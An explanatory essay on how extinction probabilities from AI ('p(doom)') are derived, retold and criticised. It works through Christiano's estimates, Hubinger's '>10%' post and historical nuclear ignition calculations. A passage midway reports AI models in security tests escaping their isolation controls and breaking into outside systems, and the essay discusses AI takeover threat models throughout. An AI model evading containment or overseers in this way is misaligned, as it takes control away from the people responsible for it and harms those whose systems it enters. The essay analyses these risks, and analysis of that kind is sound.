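# Deriving a probability of doom: what reasoning should accompany a stated chance of extinction

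## What an extinction probability states and what a derivation contains

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a future in which people live under AI systems they can no longer control. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. The term reached newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger in public.

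The figures people give range from almost zero to almost 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Hinton. It also reports the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton treats his own figure as tentative, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) appeared after Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. It reports that researchers inside a lab may say "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

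### Credence and frequency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts of probability. The first is physical chance, such as a radium atom's chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The second is credence, a person's degree of confidence. The third is evidential support, as when geologists say that their data make a major Californian earthquake probable this decade. P(doom) is a credence, so even a guess can be a probability. Someone who gives reasons for a p(doom) also claims that the evidence supports about that much confidence, and this is the claim that other people can examine.

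Many risks can be estimated by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance that a house burns down this year from how many similar houses burned last year. This doesn't work for human extinction, because the count so far is zero, and it would be zero in any world where someone was still alive to count. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an explainer for general readers, notes that we also have no base rate for how many past civilizations like ours died out, and that we cannot divide the future into equally likely cases, as we do with the faces of a die.

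Someone who says "I have no idea, so call it 50%" gets a number that depends on how they divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread probability evenly over lengths, the chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But that is the same as the chance that its face is smaller than a quarter of a square foot, which is 1/4 if we spread probability evenly over areas. Over volumes, it is 1/8. Similarly, dividing the future evenly into "extinction" and "no extinction" gives a 50% chance of extinction, while dividing it evenly into extinction, lasting disempowerment, stagnation and flourishing gives 25%, though neither division uses any evidence about AI.

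People can estimate the chance of extinction by borrowing a frequency from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. For example, the share of 60-year-old smokers who reach 80 gives a base rate for one such smoker. Choosing the class is difficult. Earlier technologies have never ended humanity, which suggests a low number, while species that met a far more capable competitor have often fared badly, which suggests a higher one. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2023) uses his own lifespan as an example. Intuitively, all the evidence relevant to his longevity fixes the right class, but he points out that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities. A base rate for doom therefore always depends on an argument for its reference class, and that argument usually affects the number more than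 the counting does.

Forecasters can also earn trust through their record. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results. Extinction would happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast, so a good record on other questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster's extinction probability is reliable.

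### Combining probabilities

Most attempts to do better than a bare guess break the outcome into pieces. The tool for this is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(A), and repeating the step for a third event, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

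For instance, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full deck is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. The second factor is 3/51 because it assumes the first ace is already gone. It is easy to forget such assumptions with less tidy events, where an early step, if true, may make the later ones far more likely.

A conjunctive decomposition splits an outcome into steps that must all happen. A burglary of an empty house needs a burglar who tries, a lock that fails and a family that is out. The chain rule multiplies the probabilities of these steps, each given the earlier ones. A disjunctive decomposition splits an outcome into alternative routes, any one of which is enough. A cellar, for example, can flood from heavy rain or from a burst pipe. If two routes cannot both happen, their probabilities add. If they can, the overlap must be subtracted, so two independent routes at 10% each give 19%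 in total. The choice between the two decompositions matters a good deal for AI, because an extra step can never raise the final probability and an extra route can never lower it. This is one reason people disagree about whether long chains of premises give answers that are too low.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms of probability let us compute further probabilities from those we put in, but they don't supply the starting ones, apart from giving 1 to the certain and 0 to the impossible. A person who replaces one guess about doom with six guesses about its premises therefore still has to say where the six came from. The six may be easier to judge, but that has to be shown case by case.

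### Event, deadline and conditions

Before anyone asks where a number came from, it has to be clear what it is a number for. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), listed some of the things people mean by the term:

- AI kills us within 5–10 years;
- AI kills us within 80–200 years;
- we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that someone does;
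- we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, assuming that someone does.

He thought there were about ten more. People who disagree about the first may really be arguing over whether language models can lead to AGI, while a dispute over the last is more likely to be about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, that is, to make it want what its makers intend. A reader of King's essay added a case in which the confusion hides agreement. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%. Both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity but probably won't kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of control as doom.

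Paul Christiano has given very different probabilities for different bad outcomes. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In spring 2023, he told a podcast that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level, and a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead (Fortune, 2023). Some listeners misread these numbers, so he wrote out a fuller set, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labor obsolete.

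| Outcome | Christiano's figure, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| … by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| … later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of a takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
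| … through AI takeover | 22% |
| … through mass death without a takeover | 9% |
| … in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

This is disjunctive decomposition, and the sums work because Christiano chose parts that do not overlap. The main rows cannot be added this way. Takeover (22%) and the death of most humans (20%) share 11 points, so the chance of at least one of them is 31%, not 42%. A journalist could cite Christiano for a "p(doom)" of 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The 46% comes closest to the definition of existential catastrophe, but Christiano would not blame AI directly for all of it, since it includes wars and other disasters that people bring on themselves in a sped-up world. None of the rows is strictly a probability of extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* nevertheless uses his 20% as an estimate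 for extinction, and its footnote gives the chance of a damaged future as 55%, although his three parts add up to 46%.

Splitting the figures also shows disagreements that a single number hides. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. On those numbers, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's figures put extinction's share below 20/46, or 43%. The comparison is rough because the time windows differ, but Buterin, whose p(doom) is much lower, thinks doom is more likely to mean extinction than Christiano does.

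Christiano's table records his past estimates. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026), but gave no percentage for it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given similar probabilities over time, but descriptions of the event have varied. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong." Later that year he gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quoted that wording in its body, under a headline about a one in four chance of "destroying humanity." In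 June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the same 10–25% as the chance that AI "wipes away our species." Three months later, an interviewer asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). He said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) printed that phrase next to its own explanation of p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity." TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster." Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentioned job losses and security risks in its headline and "dooming us all" in its text.

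It is unclear from Amodei's phrasing which of these he meant. He gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well," which leaves no probability for a middling future. A forecaster who had carefully defined the bad outcomes would presumably have left some. It seems safest to read the 25% as his credence in a very bad outcome of an unstated kind, which includes extinction, though he has not said how much of the 25% extinction accounts for.

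A stated chance of extinction depends on the deadline as much as on the event. A list of p(doom) figures will show both "10% within ten years" and "10% by 2100" as "10%," although they imply different yearly risks. If the yearly risk h is constant, a 10% chance within ten years means that (1 − h)^10 = 0.9, so h is about 1.05%. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, that yearly risk gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. A 10% chance by 2100 implies a constant yearly risk of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh as much.

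The constant rate is an assumption, and a doubtful one for AI. Physicists have measured the decay of radium and know that an old atom is as likely to decay next year as a new one. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for extinction from AI, and Christiano, for one, thought that nearly all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of powerful AI. If the danger peaks during one transition and then passes, a 10% risk in the first decade could also be the total risk by 2100. If the risk halves every decade, the total is about 19%. So anyone who extends a ten-year figure to the end of the century, or reduces a century figure to ten years, should explain how the risk changes over time.

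A stated probability may also depend on conditions. If a person gives 30% for extinction on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and 40% for that assumption, the unconditional figure is 12%, plus any chance that AI causes extinction without superintelligence. Christiano's 2026 warning was conditional. Axios quoted him as writing, "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment ..." His 2023 figures already assumed that people would try to prevent the worst outcomes. When a reader asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, he raised his 15% for takeover by systems built by humans to around 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent situation.

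A stated probability may reflect only the speaker's own judgment or also other people's. Hinton said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Either figure is a fair answer to "what is your p(doom)?", but averaging estimates of the second kind across experts risks counting the same opinions several times.

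### The parts of a derivation

A derivation states how evidence and assumptions lead to a number, in enough detail that someone else can check each step. It could contain the parts listed below. Few real estimates have them all, and the list is meant to help people read those estimates.

- The event: extinction, the death of more than half of humanity, AI takeover, or any irreversible loss.
- The deadline, with some account of how the risk spreads over the years before it.
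- The conditions, both about AI (does the number assume that superintelligence arrives?) and about people (does it assume that they try to stop the harm?).
- The premises: claims that together lead to the event, each definite enough for an opponent to deny it.
- The source of each input. This may be a count, an experiment, a survey, a physical model or somebody's judgment. Judgment is a legitimate source, as long as the reader can see that it is one.
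- The rule of combination, such as multiplying along a chain or adding up separate routes.
- Sensitivity, meaning how far the answer moves when the inputs do. Three premises at 50%, 40% and 50% multiply to 10%. Raise each by ten points and the product is 18%; lower each by ten and it is 4.8%.
- The chance that the model is wrong, for example because it leaves out a route to disaster or a safeguard.

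Christiano's 2023 figures are a convenient test case. The events are distinct, most of the deadlines are explicit, the estimates allow for human countermeasures, and readers can check the sums, such as 15% plus 7% making 22%. Christiano called the figures best guesses, said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and asked readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure. The 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was the only one he connected with his professional work, but he listed no premises from which it follows, so readers cannot check it.

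## Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the demand for reasons

Christiano set out his estimates in a table with definitions, but the figure that brought p(doom) to the general public in 2026 came in a short reply on X. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, not that it was fake. In Coxon's view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

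The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here," he replied, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," where "it" meant AI killing all humans. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Coxon's post had over 150 million views by September 10, according to Fortune (2026).

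### The reasons Hubinger gave

Hubinger did give some reasons. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he considered the risk from present models low. He worried that AI would use its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself until it reached superintelligence, and he warned that this "is happening faster than we thought." Together with the missing plan for alignment, these reasons form the outline of an argument. The argument has a gap near the end because Hubinger did not spell out how AI systems would wipe people out, as the BBC noted in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

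The outline fits the chain rule:

P(extinction by this route) = P(S) × P(M|S) × P(E|S and M)

Here S means that self-improving AI reaches superintelligence by 2036, M that people fail to align it and lose control, and E that everyone then dies before the deadline. In his posts, Hubinger argues for S and M but gives no probability for either, and he says almost nothing about E. Many combinations of probabilities would produce his figure. To take two invented examples, someone who thinks S is 60% likely, M 50% and E 35% gets 10.5%. Someone else might be nearly sure of superintelligence (95%), expect alignment to work (15% for M) and think that a failure would probably kill everyone (75%), which gives 10.7%. Both could post ">10%" while disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

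An earlier remark by Hubinger helps a little with M. He thought that if alignment only requires training away bad behavior that is easy to detect, developers can do it, and he did not expect them to fail. This suggests that most of his 10% comes from futures in which dangerous behavior is hard to detect. We can't tell from that remark how likely he thinks those futures are.

People who agree about what happened in recent incidents involving AI models can disagree about how much those incidents should raise M. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Coxon told *Wired* the incidents helped spur him to speak out. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security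 company Trail of Bits, sees mostly security incidents that better security practice can address. In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its Claude models more to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September, after finding a fourth, it stressed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

### How the figure changed in retelling

Coxon and Hubinger gave different deadlines. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The two were easy to confuse because Hubinger opened by saying that Coxon was correct. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited Coxon with Hubinger's number and used Coxon's deadline, though the article credits Hubinger and gives his ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post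 exactly but a few lines later called the figure a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized the warnings as a danger to humans "this decade."

This is a bigger change than it looks. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years comes to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full ten years. The constant rate is again only a simplifying assumption. Hubinger may well put even less of his 10% before the end of 2030, because he thinks the risk from present models is low.

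Other details changed too. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from the headline and added "without proper safeguards" to the summary. The added phrase makes the figure a conditional probability, but Hubinger's post had no such condition. If there were an even chance of having proper safeguards, a 10% risk without them would contribute only 5 percentage points to the overall risk. Stanciuc replaced "not clearly on track" with the stronger claim of not being "on a path to finding one." Newport described the researchers as building a weapon that they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying," although "more than 10%" doesn't imply that disaster is likely.

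The number also means different things to different audiences. Axios explained that researchers use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An aircraft engineer would base that figure on tests and failure records, and a listener could easily assume that Hubinger did too. But I doubt that learning the engineer's figure was a guess would make a passenger feel any better about boarding.

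Geoffrey Hinton then seemed to confirm the figure. He told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate," which Semafor reported under a headline about top AI pioneers reaffirming the warning. In the same interview he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." A month earlier, when he gave CNN his 10–20%, he added that people who state such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling," as Scribner reports. Hinton has also not always used Hubinger's deadline. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, quotes him telling an audience that he would advise governments of a 10% chance "in the next 20 years," which at a constant rate is about 5% in ten years. His support shows that Hubinger is not alone in his worry, but it would be a mistake to count it as a second measurement, because by Hinton's own account nobody has measured the risk.

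### Objections to the number

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to what a percentage implies about the person giving it. Most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead take it for an expert estimate. Gold, a software engineer, argues that no field has a track record of predicting AI extinction, whereas epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He adds that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years at the labs. Their short careers add little to his argument. If no field has a record, a longer career would not have given Hubinger one, and Hinton, with a career many times as long, finds the same 10% reasonable. The main difficulty is the missing record, which applies to everyone who offers a number, including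 people who say 0.1%.

Gold's other complaint is that a percentage implies there is evidence behind it. He accepts that stating a degree of belief can help people compare and update their views, but says these estimates aren't based on any data, model or observations. He would prefer that researchers explain publicly how things could go wrong, without giving a probability.

Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, goes further and calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign." A rain forecast rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on over a century of safety data. She argues that even an agreed method would not help with AI extinction, because there is nothing to put into the equations. She cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches on this more credible than anyone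 else's. She also points out that published figures range from "more than 0%" for Sam Altman of OpenAI to more than 95% for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In her view, such a number rests on the speaker's reputation.

I think she is right about reputation and that the figure is not a statistic, since few of the people who repeated "10%" could have said where it came from. But "nothing to plug in" is too strong. Nobody can count extinctions, but researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research or whether models get around restrictions, and these bear on S and M. The spread of estimates shows that most of them are far from whatever the shared evidence supports, though not whether they are too high or too low.

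In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) asks what the forecast is for. Harford starts with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made vague experts accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everybody's death. Tetlock's newer project has AI forecasters predict smaller disasters that people could observe. Harford then notes that predictions fill a conversation, attract attention, build the forecaster's reputation and sometimes help somebody decide. But even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision, as happened at a mainframe computer maker whose planners projected world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. They had not thought seriously about what form the computing would take, so they didn't consider whether customers would want laptops and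 game consoles instead of mainframes.

The comparison fits Hubinger's post well. A minister who accepted the 10% would still not know whether to fund better containment, license the largest training runs or seek a treaty, because the figure does not show which step of the chain creates the risk. Even so, Gaydio reports that within a day the British politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger's comments in a call for a multinational treaty on AI, a policy that the number drew attention to but could not by itself support.

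Cal Newport, a computer scientist, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He writes that we have no idea how to build it, don't know whether it is possible, and are many key innovations away if it is. He thinks scaling up language models will not be enough, and he calls the labs' hope that models will program better versions of themselves a trope from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk."

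Newport's earlier essay describes the system he thinks is at issue, an agent in which a simple program sends a language model a goal and the current situation, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. The hazard comes when developers give such an agent hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, drop the checks on its actions and let it run for days unsupervised. Newport proposes that developers stop building agents like that. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of traces from its coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

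This objection is more useful than a complaint about digits because Hubinger can see which claim he has to defend. He and Newport both think that present systems pose little risk of extinction, so the clean record of today's coding agents doesn't favor either view. They disagree about whether AI can do the research that produces much better AI. Newport's assertion that it is "not able" to needs reasons as much as Hubinger's 10% does, but he doesn't say which innovations are missing or what result would change his mind. And if we don't know whether superintelligence is possible, it is hard to see how P(S) could be close to zero.

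Some critics questioned the motive. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, was "shocked" by the posts and suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as companies head for the stock market. Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt, and said that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. A motive is a good reason not to take a number on trust, but it doesn't show what the number should have been.

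### What the number adds

Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" that same week was the kind Gold recommends, and readers couldn't tell whether he meant 2% or 40%. People who defend p(doom) on internet forums emphasize this problem. One of them pointed out that AI safety researchers often seem cheerful and, if asked, will call the risk "high," just as a climate scientist might about climate change. Asking for a number reveals that some of those researchers mean everyone they know will probably be killed.

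The host of *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk, makes a more modest claim for the question. He reckons the answer carries about one bit of information. He would not argue over 30% against 70%, but he says more than a third of his guests either balk at the idea of giving a probability or give a tiny one like 0.1%, and their policy views often follow from that. When Max Tegmark gave more than 90% in one debate and Dean Ball less than 0.1%, the host found their policy dispute much easier to understand. Hubinger's ">10%" carries roughly one bit too, since it excludes a negligible risk but leaves open everything from 11% to near certainty.

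*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum essay, argues that the number is useful for starting a conversation. Asking "what do you believe" leads to "why do you believe that," and from then on the discussion should be about reasons, not calibration. The writer's own figure is around 80%, though they admit to being "widely uncalibrated." Most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone on the planet from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little comes from the chance that the writer is wrong about everything. This is hardly a full derivation, but it is more informative than the 80% alone because it shows that the writer thinks superintelligence without such a ban means close to certain death, a claim that others can dispute.

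The essay also shows how the question goes wrong. Its author would take an answer below 1% from an AI developer as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways." But Newport knows the arguments and rejects a premise. Forum critics of the term complain about this habit of using the number, whether high or low, to decide whom to ignore.

Those critics also object that a bare probability hides what the speaker expects people to do. Suppose one person believes that superintelligence would be harmless, and another believes it would kill everyone but trusts governments to halt it in time. Both might say 5%. If the second person's 5% reassures governments, they may not impose the halt it depends on. A common reply is that no single person's choices change the probability by much, so it can be treated like any other forecast. That is fair for most people,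 but less so for the head of a lab or a government.

### Data for an event that has never happened

A strict demand for data would rule out every quantified warning about a new kind of catastrophe, including the correct ones, because there are no cases to count before the first one occurs. For extinction, the data could never arrive in time. The same demand would also rule out a reassuring estimate such as 0.01%. Gold avoids part of this problem because he allows warnings in words. But someone deciding how much money or delay to accept to reduce the danger still needs to know roughly how large it is, and will end up choosing a number privately if nobody offers one in public.

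The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses probability in this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1% (he means 0.1 percentage points, or a thousandth of the world's population), the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation requires an estimate of how much the work would change the risk, but the result is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. Gowers does not know how worried he ought to be and says he will not urge a particular position. He sorts the debate into layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the standard rejoinders, and the rejoinders to those. He admits that until recently his own case against worrying came from the first layer. For instance, he had argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want us dead.

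### Yudkowsky's alternative

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using the term p(doom), although he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and many people assumed that he had coined the term. In 2008 he was already advising against turning non-numerical thinking into numerical probabilities, on the principle that numbers should come from numbers. He suggests that people who want to exchange statements that reveal how they think the world works name the minimum policy, both necessary and sufficient, that they think would prevent extinction.

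In response to his suggestion, one forum user, Orthonormal, thought that p(doom) had grown naturally out of Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity," which urged readers to work on improving humanity's log-odds of survival. Others found the question itself unclear. They asked whether he meant a UN treaty, American regulation, or the conduct of a few people at the top labs, and why he wanted a single policy when several insufficient ones might be enough together. They also asked what counts as preventing extinction, since a policy might cut the risk from 50% to 10%, or to 1%, and Yudkowsky's wording does not specify how low is enough. One defender compared the question to asking how to fix a door. "Replace the broken hinge" is a good answer, and adding the probability that the new hinge will work does not improve it. The reply was that doors are far easier to deal with than the future. In 1920,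 nobody could have given that kind of answer if asked for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

The most constructive response was to ask for the probability of a bad outcome given an assumption about how AI systems turn out and a strategy for reducing the risk. Hubinger, for example, could estimate the ten-year risk if the labs carry on as now, and the risk under a treaty like the one Jones called for. The speaker would still have to commit to a view of what would help, as Yudkowsky wanted, but could also account for policies that only help somewhat. This kind of question takes more work to answer, and the answer is hard to fit into a post on X.

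### What it is fair to ask for

People who asked Hubinger where the 10% came from were asking for different things. Asking for past cases of AI extinction is unfair, because no one could honestly provide them for any number, high or low. It is fair to ask for data on the separate steps where such data exist. For example, Hubinger said that self-improvement is going faster than expected. Anthropic can observe its pace, so it is reasonable to ask what was expected and what happened.

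Others want a model, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, offers a standard form for one, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability (R = H × E × V). The exposure is whatever could be lost, here all human lives, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. Strictly, this product is an expected loss. To get a probability of extinction, we multiply the chance that each hazard occurs by the chance that it then kills everyone, and add the results, correcting for overlap. Benthall's main complaint is that "AI" is too vague a description of the hazard. If the fear is an engineered virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and whether one could kill everybody is a question for epidemiologists. If AI only brings such a virus forward by some years, public health institutions deserve much of the worry that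 now goes to AI. If the fear is that AI systems dominate us for their own ends, we should study how people have resisted domination before, and what energy and components the machines would depend on.

These are good questions about E, the step that Hubinger's posts barely covered. But a full model is a lot to ask of everyone who voices a fear. It seems fair to ask for one when a government plans to base a rule on the figure, or when someone insists on 10% over 3%.

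Asking for reasons is a much smaller request, and anyone who publishes a probability of extinction can meet it. Hubinger met it in part, and he could have met most of the rest by adding a few sentences on roughly how likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2036, how likely alignment is to fail, and why a failure would kill everyone rather than leave people alive but powerless. Newport could then have disputed a specific probability for S, and epidemiologists could have checked what Hubinger wrote about E.

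## Extinction probabilities calculated by physicists

Some of Hubinger's critics contrasted his 10% with numbers based on physics and long records. Physicists have had to ask whether their own projects might destroy the world, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. They could draw on tested theories and a great many measurements, so these cases show how well an extinction probability can be supported when the theory and data are good.

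### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, a group of physicists at Berkeley were discussing nuclear bombs when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to react too, the reaction might spread around the planet. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely."

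Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full analysis in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy.

To calculate the gains, they needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, which nobody had measured. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so they assumed that nuclei react practically every time they collide. This gave each nucleus an effective target area of about two barns (the barn is a unit of area used for nuclei). In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at around an eighth of a barn.

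The losses come from electrons, which gain energy from the hot nuclei around them and radiate it when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. Near the top of the range, at about a hundred billion degrees, losses exceeded gains by only a low single-digit factor, which they called disquieting. But heating enough air to that temperature would take bombs far larger than any then planned, and in so large a fireball the radiation would carry off even more energy by colliding with electrons on its way out.

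Others can check this derivation because it has a defined event, a physical model, a source for each input and a stated margin. Its result is a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. If the model is right and the ratio stays above one even on exaggerated assumptions, the air will not burn. The three physicists had doubts about the model but did not quantify them. They mentioned a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

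In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to set the oceans alight. Their result describes the margin of safety better than a probability would. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

### The origin of "three in a million"

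Robert Oppenheimer, who was to head the bomb project, took Teller's worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, in 1942 according to Bethe, or in July 1943 according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. A probability still became attached to the story. It first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not go ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth proved to be more than "approximately three in one million," and that "calculation proved the figures slightly less." Three in a million was therefore the most risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was an unstated figure just below it. Buck gave both in her own words rather than quoting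 Compton.

Nobody has found a calculation behind Compton's figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) finds "nothing resembling a catastrophe risk estimate" in the 1946 report, and no results from which one could be calculated. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head." In the 1970s, Bethe had instead blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton, and written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

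Kent infers that Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. This is weak evidence, since Kent also says the article caused no controversy, so Compton had little reason to reply. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations that settled the matter for everyone else, so if Compton did give a figure, he may well have been guessing.

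Later writers changed the number. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley, who revived the scare in 1975, presented three in a million as the calculated risk. An addendum to Horgan's interview and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both give "one in three million," which is one-ninth as large. The PC Gamer article reports a 2025 proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate a "Compton constant," the probability that we lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. No one knows how Compton arrived at his own figure, and it may have rested on a similar feeling.

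### Bounds from cosmic rays

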